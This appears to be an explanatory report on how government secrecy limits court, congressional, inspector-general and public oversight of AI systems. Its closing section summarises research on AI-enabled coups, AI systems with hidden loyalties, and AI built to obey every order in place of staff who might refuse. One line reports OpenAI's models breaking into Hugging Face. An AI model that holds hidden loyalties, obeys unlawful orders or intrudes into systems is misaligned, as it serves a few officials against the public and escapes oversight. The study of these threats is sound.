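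- **The defendant can't present a valid defense without it.** In *Molerio v. FBI*, a job applicant said the FBI had rejected him because of his father's politics. The judges privately reviewed the FBI's explanation, agreed that it was both lawful and secret, and dismissed the case.
- **Any trial would risk exposing secrets because they are central to the dispute.** In *Sterling v. Tenet*, a court dismissed a CIA officer's racial discrimination suit because it would have had to examine how the agency assigns and judges its covert staff.

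None of these things happened in *Reynolds* itself. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court, and the widows settled.

Decades later, the daughter of one of the victims found the declassified accident report on the internet. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to make changes meant to prevent one. The families said the report contained nothing about the secret equipment and accused the government of having deceived the Supreme Court. They lost, first before a district judge, who thought the report could have revealed developments in Air Force engineering, and then in an appeals court, which found that the Air Force's original statements could reasonably be read as truthful. But the justices had upheld the claim because they thought the report might mention the secret electronic equipment, and they did not open it to check.

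### Secret prisons and wiretaps

According to Goitein, the government claimed the privilege fairly sparingly for 50 years and then more often after the September 11, 2001, attacks. It also began asking judges to dismiss cases before either side had gathered evidence. Several of those cases concerned extraordinary rendition, in which the CIA seized terrorism suspects and secretly moved them to other countries for interrogation.

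Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said the CIA had taken him from Macedonia to Afghanistan, where he was held, and then released him in Albania. In 2007 a federal appeals court dismissed his suit because he couldn't prove his claims, and the defendants couldn't answer them, without revealing how the CIA organized such operations. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men sued a company they said had planned the CIA's flights. Three appeals judges let the case continue in 2009, but a larger panel of the same court dismissed it the next year because it saw no feasible way to decide whether the company was liable without an unjustifiable risk of revealing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

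*Jeppesen* matters for AI because the defendant was a contractor. If an AI company supplies software for a secret operation and someone sues the company over the result, the government can intervene and ask the court to dismiss the case. If the court agrees, the company may never have to answer the claim, even if its own mistake caused the harm.

The government had less success in its first surveillance cases. After the public learned in 2005 that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' communications without warrants, customers sued AT&T for helping the agency. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, a judge refused to dismiss their case because the government and the company had already disclosed so much about the program. In 2008, Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity, which ended most of the suits against them.

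### What the Supreme Court decided in 2022

The Supreme Court upheld two claims of privilege in March 2022. The first involved Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo detainee who wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his alleged torture. The European Court of Human Rights had concluded that he was held in Poland, and a former Polish president had acknowledged that the country hosted a CIA site. The majority held that the location could still be a state secret, because confirmation from the contractors would amount to confirmation from the CIA.

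This ruling would help the government in a lawsuit based on leaked documents about an AI system. Even if newspapers had described the system in detail, the government could argue that official confirmation would do further harm. For example, foreign partners might stop sharing data for the system if they thought the United States couldn't keep their role secret.

The second case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, was about illegal surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a judge privately review secret surveillance records to decide whether the government acted lawfully. The plaintiffs argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. All nine justices disagreed, partly because the act never mentions the privilege.

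The Court left the most important disputes open. In *Fazaga* it did not decide whether the privilege should end the case or only remove some evidence. In *Zubaydah* it avoided setting a general rule for how far judges should defer to the executive or when they should read the evidence themselves. Goitein calls the reasoning in *Fazaga* incoherent because the Court said the two procedures could coexist but did not explain which one a judge should follow when they conflict.

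In March 2025 the Trump administration claimed the state secrets privilege to withhold information from a judge who was investigating whether officials had disobeyed him. In *J.G.G. v. Trump*, Judge James Boasberg had ordered a halt to deportations of Venezuelans under a 1798 wartime law, and he wanted to know when planes carrying some of them to El Salvador had taken off. Much of this information was already on public flight-tracking websites. The claim did not end the inquiry, and in April he found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, though an appeals panel later threw out that finding. A judge who ordered an agency to stop using an AI system would need similar operational details, such as when the agency had last run it, to check that it had obeyed.

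### Why nobody has a full count

Elsea and Liu call claims of the state secrets privilege "relatively rare" but give no total, which would depend on what counts as a claim. For example, in 1979 an appeals court withheld secret documents from the inventor of a cryptographic device, who was suing the government for patent infringement. The court relied on a sworn statement from the NSA's director, although nobody had formally claimed the privilege. In 2012 the government asked a judge to pause a CIA employee's discrimination suit because it might claim the privilege later. Contractors have also apparently tried to claim the privilege on their own.

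A count based on published opinions would miss cases that settled before a judge ruled, claims in sealed filings, and people who never sued because their lawyers expected the government to claim the privilege.

### Has the government used it in an AI case?

The closest known example is a suit claiming that the government infringed a patent and copyrights on "object-based identification software". Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government used the privilege to defeat the claims. It is unclear whether the software used AI, but the case shows that an inventor can avoid a secrecy order, get a patent and still be unable to enforce it against the government.

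The best-known AI cases against the government are Anthropic's two challenges to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The government is not publicly known to have made a state secrets claim in either. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the Pentagon cited two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

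In California, Anthropic won most of its claims in August 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, and the government filed its entire record on the public docket. The judge found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them. She also held that before labeling an organization a security risk, the government must normally disclose its unclassified reasons and let the organization respond, unless there is a particular need for urgency.

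Anthropic lost the other case a month later (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was two to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. The law in that case lets the government give judges classified evidence that the company never sees, without claiming the state secrets privilege.

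If the government claimed the privilege in such a case, the result would be hard to predict. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove software from Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company, and said it had also reviewed classified information supporting the decision. A court dismissed the company's suit for other reasons. Elsea and Liu explain that if the secret part of such a record were excluded, a judge might either send the decision back to the agency because nobody could properly review it or dismiss the suit because the agency had lost its defense. An AI company would get another chance only if the judge sent the decision back.

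### A traveler and a secret model

Suppose border officers have held a nurse from Ohio for hours on eight trips. She believes that a classified AI system, which scores travelers using flight records and intercepted messages, has mistakenly put her on the terrorist watchlist. The government will neither confirm nor deny that she is on the list or that the system exists.

To have standing, she must show that she suffered a real injury and that the government caused it. The detentions help her because she can prove them without secret evidence. Someone the system only watched would have much more trouble. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Bush*, the Treasury Department had accidentally given a Muslim charity a top-secret document that allegedly proved the NSA had spied on it. The judges read the document in private and ruled that the charity couldn't use it. Without the document, the charity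 couldn't show that it had been a target, so it had no standing on that basis. The nurse should therefore sue over the detentions and treat the AI system as one possible explanation for them.

Next, the nurse has to get evidence. In *Rahman v. Chertoff* (2008), officers had repeatedly detained a group of travelers at the border, and the government argued that telling them whether they were on the watchlist could help terrorists avoid detection. The judge ordered it to tell them anyway, with restrictions on how they could use the answer, because people stopped so many times already knew that the government was interested in them. But he let the government withhold its policies and procedures for the list. By similar reasoning, the nurse might learn that she is on the list but not how the system picked her.

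Explaining the model's decision is the hardest part, because the government can say that its design is secret. A similar claim ended *White v. Raytheon* (2008), in which a Navy pilot's wife sued the manufacturer of the Patriot missile that killed him, alleging a malfunction. The judge thought she might be able to make her basic case without secret evidence, but he dismissed the suit because Raytheon couldn't defend itself without revealing how the missile worked. Similarly, the nurse might have good evidence that the system was wrong about her, but the government could reply that it can't show why the system is reliable without describing it.

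The government could also argue that even a small explanation is dangerous, because facts that are harmless on their own can together reveal a secret. Courts call this the mosaic theory. If the nurse learned that one trip had raised her score, for example, other travelers could avoid that route. A judge can sometimes release part of a document and black out the rest, but some judges doubt they can tell which details are safe to release.

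Suppose the judge agrees to look at everything in private. If a human analyst had put the nurse on the list, the file might contain the analyst's reasons, but a model's weights don't contain reasons a judge could read. The judge would need to see the information the system had about her, the score it gave her, its error rate and a record of what staff did with the score. The judge could also order the agency to run the system again with one detail changed, such as a flight she never took. If the agency hadn't kept these records, a private review would reveal little.

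Her chances therefore depend partly on what she claims. If she claims the system confused her with someone with the same name, the judge could check by comparing two files. If she claims it is biased against people born in a certain country, the judge would need results for thousands of travelers, which the agency would probably fight much harder to keep secret.

### Do judges defer too much?

Goitein argues that courts treat state secrets differently from every other kind of privileged evidence. When a lawyer refuses to reveal a client's confidences, the trial goes on without them. In state secrets cases, judges often dismiss the suit before anyone has identified the evidence, based on the government's prediction of what it would contain. If the missing evidence would have helped the government defend itself, the plaintiff loses, even though the government chose to withhold it. The 2009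 policy was meant to make claims rarer and better justified, but in her view it changed nothing in practice.

Some deference makes sense because an intelligence agency knows more than a judge about what a foreign government could infer from a document, and a court can't take back a secret once it is out. The privilege can also cost the government money, as the Navy found in its dispute over the stealth aircraft. But deference is easier to justify when the judge has read the evidence and not just an official's description of it.

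Judges can read the evidence in private, as they did in *Molerio* and *Al-Haramain*. This guards against the most obvious abuse, in which officials call an embarrassing document secret and nobody checks. But the judge hears from only one side. If a judge asked how a classified model works, only the agency and its contractor would answer, unless the court found an independent expert with a clearance.

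Congress has required or allowed private review in several kinds of cases, including challenges to terrorist designations, economic sanctions and decisions on foreign investment. Rather than dismiss the case, a judge can then decide whether the government acted lawfully. But Elsea and Liu think the reasoning in *Fazaga* probably extends to similar laws, which would let the government claim the privilege even where Congress had provided for private review.

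Judges have sometimes refused to accept the government's vague warnings about secrecy, as in *Hepting* and *Rahman*. In the 2012 CIA discrimination suit, the judge wouldn't pause the case merely because the government might claim the privilege, and suggested blacking out classified facts and using false names for covert staff. But all three rulings came from trial courts before the 2022 decision in *Zubaydah*, which weakens the argument that a widely reported program is no longer secret.

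The government faces stricter rules when it prosecutes someone. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with an unclassified substitute such as a summary. If no substitute would give the defendant a fair chance, the government may have to drop the charge. Under the surveillance law at issue in *Fazaga*, the government may similarly have to choose between disclosing the records and giving up the evidence. Elsea and Liu suggest that Congress could adopt rules like the 1980 act's for civil suits.

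If prosecutors charged the nurse with a crime and relied on the AI system's findings, she would therefore have a better chance of learning how the system reached them than she has as a plaintiff. But the government can keep her on the watchlist for years without charging her.

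## What would Congress, inspectors and the public still learn?

Congress would still learn about most secret AI programs in intelligence and defense, because statutes require agencies to report them to certain committees. Inspectors general could often see more detail than Congress, unless an agency head stopped them. The public would learn the general rules but very little about particular systems.

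Those statutes were written for spying and weapons, so Congress learns little through them about the White House's review of new AI models. Even the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee has had to ask about the review in a public letter.

### The intelligence committees

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president and the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They have to report significant plans in advance, as well as significant failures and illegal activities. If the NSA wanted a language model to decide which intercepted messages analysts read, it would probably have to tell the committees first. If the model then discarded messages about a planned attack, the agency would have to report that too.

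But the agency is the first to judge what is significant, and it may consider the need to protect sensitive sources and methods. It might not think new software in an existing program is worth reporting. A committee that learned years ago how analysts choose surveillance targets might never hear that a model now makes the first selection.

Stricter rules apply to covert action, which is an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the United States' role. The president must approve each one in writing and normally tell both intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight members: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The president must explain this restriction in writing, and the other committee members should still get a general description. The eight-member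 rule could cover an AI-run propaganda campaign in another country, but not software that sorts intercepted calls, because collecting intelligence is not covert action.

Presidents have sometimes restricted notice anyway. After the September 11 attacks, the George W. Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult his staff, felt unable to evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. A senator told about an AI system under the same conditions would be worse off, since she would need to know what data the developers had tested it on and how often it failed.

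### Military programs and the people who can read about them

The defense secretary must report every year to the armed services and appropriations committees on the department's special access programs, including each program's budget. A new program can't start until 30 days after the committees are told about it.

The secretary can waive the normal report for a program if reporting it would harm national security. Only the chair and senior minority member of each of these committees then get the information. Most of the members who vote on the money for a "waived" program don't know it exists. If the Pentagon ran an AI targeting system as a waived program, only a handful of lawmakers could question it.

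Members of Congress don't need a security clearance or a background check to see classified information, because election to office qualifies them. House members must first sign a secrecy oath. The executive branch and congressional committees still limit members' access to particular programs.

Congressional staff need clearances, and few people have a clearance, understand machine learning and want to work for Congress. Congress also closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. The committees therefore depend on the agencies and companies they oversee for much of their technical knowledge. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic met with a House committee to discuss models with advanced hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative Andrew Garbarino said such meetings help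 make sure "Congress is asking the right questions".

A lawmaker who learns something troubling can't easily tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, asked the director of national intelligence in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so. The public found out three months later from documents that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but a member who reveals a secret there can lose access to other secrets.

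### What lawmakers asked about the AI framework

The White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release doesn't clearly fall under any of these reporting laws, so lawmakers have had to ask for it. It is not a covert action, and nobody has described it as a special access program. The NSA's tests of models may count as an intelligence activity, but the rules for companies probably do not.

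On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials a list of nine questions, which appears in the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They wanted to know:

- what standards the government uses to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and which officials decide
- what legal authority it has, including for changes to a model that officials request informally
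- how a company can present evidence or appeal
- whether independent experts can take part in the testing

The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns about the models it restricted in June. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days and allowed a classified annex, so officials could have replied without making sensitive details public.

One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), so he is among the eight members whom a president would tell about the most sensitive covert action. He may have learned more in private than he could ask about in public, but the letter suggests that he did not know the basic rules.

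No public reply to the letter is known. Two Democratic senators wrote again in October to ask how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Some Republicans were also uneasy. Senator Todd Young of Indiana had warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared with Trump and AI executives at the White House in late September, promised "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

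The White House could ignore these letters because the members who wrote them were in the minority or were not writing on behalf of a committee. Individual members can request information but, unlike committees, cannot subpoena it. In 2017, the Justice Department took the position that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no power to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee authorizes them to.

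Congress did have something to bargain with. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability for doing so, and the shield was due to expire on September 30. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, quotes a senior official admitting that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Lawmakers could have made renewal conditional on seeing the program's terms.

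### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The reporting laws will stay the same, and the group of eight will still have four members from each party. But Democrats will chair the committees, so they can issue subpoenas over the questions that went unanswered in August and call officials to testify.

Companies will probably be easier to question than the White House, and several of them have read the framework. But because of Trump's November order on contractors, a company that depends on federal work may withhold whatever the White House calls privileged and let a court decide. Lawsuits against the executive branch can outlast a Congress. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

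Congress may get the framework faster by withholding part of an office's budget until the office hands it over. Trump could veto that spending bill, but he needs spending bills to keep the government open. A separate law requiring publication would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Senate majority can also delay nominees, including those for inspector general, until it gets answers.

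### Inspectors general, auditors and the privacy board

An inspector general has a legal right to an agency's records and can subpoena documents from its contractors. For a classified AI system, an inspector general with cleared staff could in principle get all the records an audit needs and interview the people who used the system, a level of access Congress rarely gets.

However, several agency heads can stop an inspector general's work on national security grounds. The defense secretary can block an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters, and the director of national intelligence and the CIA director have similar powers. They must explain the decision to congressional committees, so at least some lawmakers should learn that an audit was blocked. The commerce secretary has no such power, so the Commerce Department's inspector general could examine the export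 letter to Anthropic or the reported pause in publishing AI test results.

Inspectors general have less job security than they used to. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department, without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Career staff can continue an audit without a permanent leader, but an inspector general who has seen colleagues fired may hesitate to start one that would embarrass the president.

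No inspector general covers the White House. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which holds the framework, belongs to the Executive Office of the President, and Congress never created an inspector general for it. The inspectors general at the Commerce and Defense Departments could examine what their own agencies do under the framework, but none of them has clear authority over the National Cyber Director's office.

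The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has broader reach but less power over secrets. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president designates as intelligence. The president or the budget director can also block a suit over certain internal deliberations. In 2002, GAO sued Vice President Cheney for the names of people who had met with his energy task force, which had consulted industry in private. A judge dismissed the case because GAO had not shown that it had standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal.

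GAO does better with unclassified systems. In 2023 it checked the lists of AI uses that civilian agencies must publish. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and GAO found that most of the lists were incomplete or inaccurate. GAO could still do this kind of check even if the government classified much more AI research. It doesn't cover defense and intelligence agencies, because they don't have to publish such lists.

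The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs and can see classified records. In 2014, it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had no adequate basis in the law the government had cited. An AI system that scores travelers for links to terrorism would fall within its mandate, but AI for code-breaking normally would not. In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. That left one member and no quorum, so the board could not begin new investigations or issue official reports. In May, a judge ruled that two of the removals were illegal, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

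### What the public can get under FOIA

Four of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most for AI:

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified records.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. A 1959 law protects almost anything about the NSA's activities, classified or not.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a company's test results or list of customers.
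- **Exemption 5** covers internal deliberations, legal advice and some presidential communications.

FOIA applies to agencies, which excludes the president's closest staff. An appeals court held in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency under FOIA. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Office of the National Cyber Director is an agency. If the White House moved the framework to the council, requesters might have to wait until at least five years after Trump's term ends.

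Requesters have had some success with civilian agencies. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained records about the government's use of AI to cut regulations, then sued for more. Requesters have found it harder to get even unclassified facts from the military. In September 2026 the nonprofit news organization The War Horse sued the Defense Department for refusing to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI (Democracy Defenders Fund, *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records*, 2026).

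### The ACLU's suit over the NSA

In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to obtain studies, plans and reports on how the NSA uses AI and how this affects people's rights. Two ACLU lawyers, Rather and Toomey, wrote that the agency used AI to help gather foreign intelligence, process human language, search networks for threats and monitor its own analysts. The public knew little else about how the agency used AI.

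The disputed records include a joint report by the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department on the NSA's use of AI, as well as plans, some of which Congress had ordered. When the ACLU sued, the NSA had released none of these records, even in redacted form. Secrecy had not stopped the inspectors from investigating, but it kept the public from learning whether they had found anything wrong.

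The NSA had good reasons to withhold some of this. If a report listed the languages the agency's software handles badly, targets would know which language to use. That doesn't justify withholding every page. The agency could say whether it tests its tools for errors about Americans without revealing how the tools work. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, but judges usually accept a detailed sworn statement that nothing can be separated, and the 1959 law makes the NSA's case easier.

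### Protect Democracy's suit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the AI framework on August 7, 2026. It also asked who took part, on what terms and under what legal authority. Ten days later, the National Cyber Director's office replied that it had limited resources and needed more than the usual 20 working days. The group sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to speed up the process.

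By mid-September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, but did not say how many passages were missing. The readable parts showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had joined the discussions.

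That month the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office, replying for all four agencies, said it had found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. It did provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes:

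| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index is more informative than the 132 pages. The earliest message to the companies dates from June 25, so officials were approving partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. They chose the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the government, which suggests that companies propose candidates and officials approve them. The only record the government listed on its legal authority is a draft of an order Trump had not yet signed. The government identified no final legal opinion, though it may have other legal advice that it did not consider relevant.

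The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with a White House official's description of it in August as unclassified. Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that it was not asking for classified information, but the October letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have spoken imprecisely, or only parts of the document may be secret. Officials may also have classified it later, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a record.

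The other exemptions are open to challenge too. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the 2015 law behind GOLD EAGLE, but that law protects threat information that companies share with the government, and the government wrote the framework itself. Exemption 5 covers drafts and advice, but the Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency can't use it to hide the rules it actually applies. Showing the framework to companies also weakens the claim that it is an internal document.

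The administration may do better by arguing that the framework is a presidential communication, because that protection can cover final decisions. But in 2013 a judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely as policy. The case for withholding the messages that name trusted partners is stronger, because an attacker could use a customer list to find out who has the most powerful models. No court is known to have ruled on any of these arguments.

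More than two dozen groups from the left and right signed a letter asking for at least part of the framework to be published, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports two defenses of the secrecy, that it protects national security and that the document was still changing. The second defense is weak, because officials already use the framework and could publish each new version.

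### Whistleblowers and leaks

An employee or contractor can lawfully report wrongdoing in a secret intelligence program to an inspector general. This includes an AI company's engineer who works on an agency's system. Under a 1998 law, the inspector has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. If the inspector doesn't find it credible, the whistleblower can still go to the committees after getting instructions on how to protect the secrets.

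An urgent concern includes a serious abuse or a violation of law, but not a difference of opinion about policy. An engineer who finds analysts illegally using a model to search Americans' messages clearly has an urgent concern, but one who thinks a targeting model makes too many mistakes may be told that the acceptable error rate is a matter of policy.

Officials can also obstruct the process. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days. The Justice Department had concluded that the complaint wasn't an urgent concern under the law. The committees found out because the inspector told them it existed, and they received it within weeks. Trump fired the inspector the next year. The law forbids retaliation against intelligence whistleblowers, but they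 generally can't sue, so they mostly have to seek help inside the executive branch.

Leaks bypass all of these overseers. If the framework was unclassified, the unnamed people who described it to reporters risked their jobs or their access to the White House. If the government is right that it is classified, future sources also risk prison, and American courts don't accept the public interest as a defense. The October letter could therefore discourage leaks even if a judge later rejects it.

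### State disclosure laws

State laws can make AI companies publish information that the federal government doesn't. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They can black out passages to protect national security or comply with federal law, but must keep the complete version for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

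A state can't force a company to reveal information that federal law requires it to keep secret. State laws also cover what developers do, so the public learns little from them about how a federal agency uses a model. Even their coverage of developers has gaps. Axios noted in September that no state law covered what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that Congress had not passed a law on reporting such incidents.

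### Which checks secrecy removes

The table sorts the effects on each group of overseers. It describes what the law allows, and in practice an agency may reveal less.

| AI activity | Congress | Inspectors and auditors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency screens visa applications | Left alone | Left alone | Mostly left alone; FOIA still protects some details |
| The NSA sorts intercepted messages | Narrowed, mainly to the intelligence committees | Narrowed; inspectors have access unless an agency head blocks them | Removed, except for general policies |
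| The Pentagon runs a waived special access program | Narrowed to a few committee leaders | Narrowed; the defense secretary can block an audit | Removed |
| The White House reviews new models | Narrowed; no clear right to notice, but committees can subpoena | Nearly removed at the White House, narrowed at other agencies | Removed for now, while the lawsuit continues |
| A company keeps its own research quiet at an agency's request | Narrowed; committees can question the company if they hear of the request | Narrowed to the agency's side | Removed unless the company or a leaker speaks |

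Oversight of the White House review is weaker than its level of secrecy suggests. If the review were a Pentagon special access program, the defense secretary would have to tell at least a few committee leaders about it, and an inspector general could examine it unless the secretary objected. Congress could close most of this gap without making secrets public. It could require the National Cyber Director to send certain committees the framework, the list of trusted partners and a record of each model officials delayed. It could also give an existing inspector general authority over the review.

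## Does secrecy make it easier to concentrate power with AI?

Secrecy can make it easier for a few officials to gain power with AI, mainly by delaying when anyone who could stop them finds out. The officials would also need AI that can do the work of people who might refuse to help them, and their opponents would have to lack comparable AI. No US official is publicly known to have used secret AI this way, so the argument is hypothetical.

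In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks starts from the idea of a black box, a system whose inner workings people can't see. Classification already makes national security decisions a black box to most outsiders. AI adds another, since even the people who use a model often can't tell why it recommended something. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks explains that she doesn't assume officials mean harm. Secrecy also encourages carelessness and groupthink, which outsiders with different views help to correct.

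In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wanted to take over a government has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties. A small group could also get exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

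Together, these works suggest an argument about secrecy:

1. AI can do the work of staff who might otherwise refuse an unlawful order or report it.
2. Secrecy keeps people outside the program from seeing how officials use the AI.
3. The executive decides who gets a clearance, and so who is inside.
4. Therefore, a few officials could use powerful AI with nobody in a position to stop them.

### Can AI replace the people who might refuse?

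The executive's own staff are one of the main checks on it, as O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Soldiers and civil servants often disagree with the president, have their own duty to obey the law, and can go to prison for breaking it. An AI system would not fear prison or disgrace, and unless the law required otherwise, the government could have it built to obey every order.

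O'Keefe imagines a system that combines information the government already holds or can lawfully get, such as camera footage, intelligence reports and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants to find out more and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes. An administration could use it to investigate opponents and not allies. Each charge might be true, and defendants rarely win by arguing that prosecutors singled them out. Officials using human investigators would need many agents to go along with this, and some agents would notice which people's files they never received.

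That kind of abuse could happen in a country that still holds elections, and with much less capable AI than a coup would require. Davidson and his co-authors describe systems that could replace most of a military or civil service. O'Keefe expects AI to do the work of entire bureaucracies only "eventually". Until then, officials would still need people to choose the data, repair the system and act on its results. For a long time, then, AI would reduce the number of people who know about an abuse, but not to a handful.

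Human staff have also been a less reliable check than the argument assumes. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing Black men with syphilis in Alabama, and it kept withholding treatment after penicillin became a known cure in the 1940s. Researchers published the results in medical journals, but the study became a scandal only in 1972, when Peter Buxtun, who had learned of it through his job at the service, took it to the press. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unreliable forensic tests before he made the problem public. Many colleagues went along for years in both cases, but an employee did eventually expose each one, and an AI system in that job might never have objected.

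Developers could instead build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as O'Keefe proposed in earlier work. He now thinks this isn't enough, because the law always has gaps and a clever system would be good at finding them. The government could also replace a model that refuses too much, as Trump told agencies to do after Anthropic ruled out some military uses. That dispute was public, but if it had been about a classified system, people might never have learned that a supplier objected.

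### A rough calculation about leaks

If AI lets officials run a program with fewer people, fewer people can leak it. A simple model from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives some idea of how much this might matter. Grimes developed it to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have been very unlikely to stay secret.

The model assumes that every insider has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in a given year, and that one leak is enough. With *N* insiders, the expected number of leaks per year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that the secret comes out within *t* years is *L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

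Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the syphilis study, the FBI's forensic tests and PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, then worked backwards from the number of insiders and years. The estimates ranged from about 4 leaks per million insiders per year for PRISM to about 245 for the FBI case.

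For 10,000 insiders at the lowest rate, φ is about 0.04 expected leaks per year. Over five years, that gives 0.2 expected leaks and an 18% chance of at least one. The same formula gives the other figures in the table.

| Insiders | Chance of exposure in five years at the lowest leak rate | At the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |

Grimes (2016) later published a *Correction* because the original formula was wrong for cases where the number of insiders changes. The error doesn't affect these figures, which assume a constant number.

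These figures are still only illustrative. They depend heavily on *p*, since 100 insiders are about 60 times more likely to be exposed at the highest rate in the table than at the lowest. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) raises the more basic problem that Grimes could only study secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many programs of the same size stayed hidden, so the true leak rate could be lower than any of his estimates.

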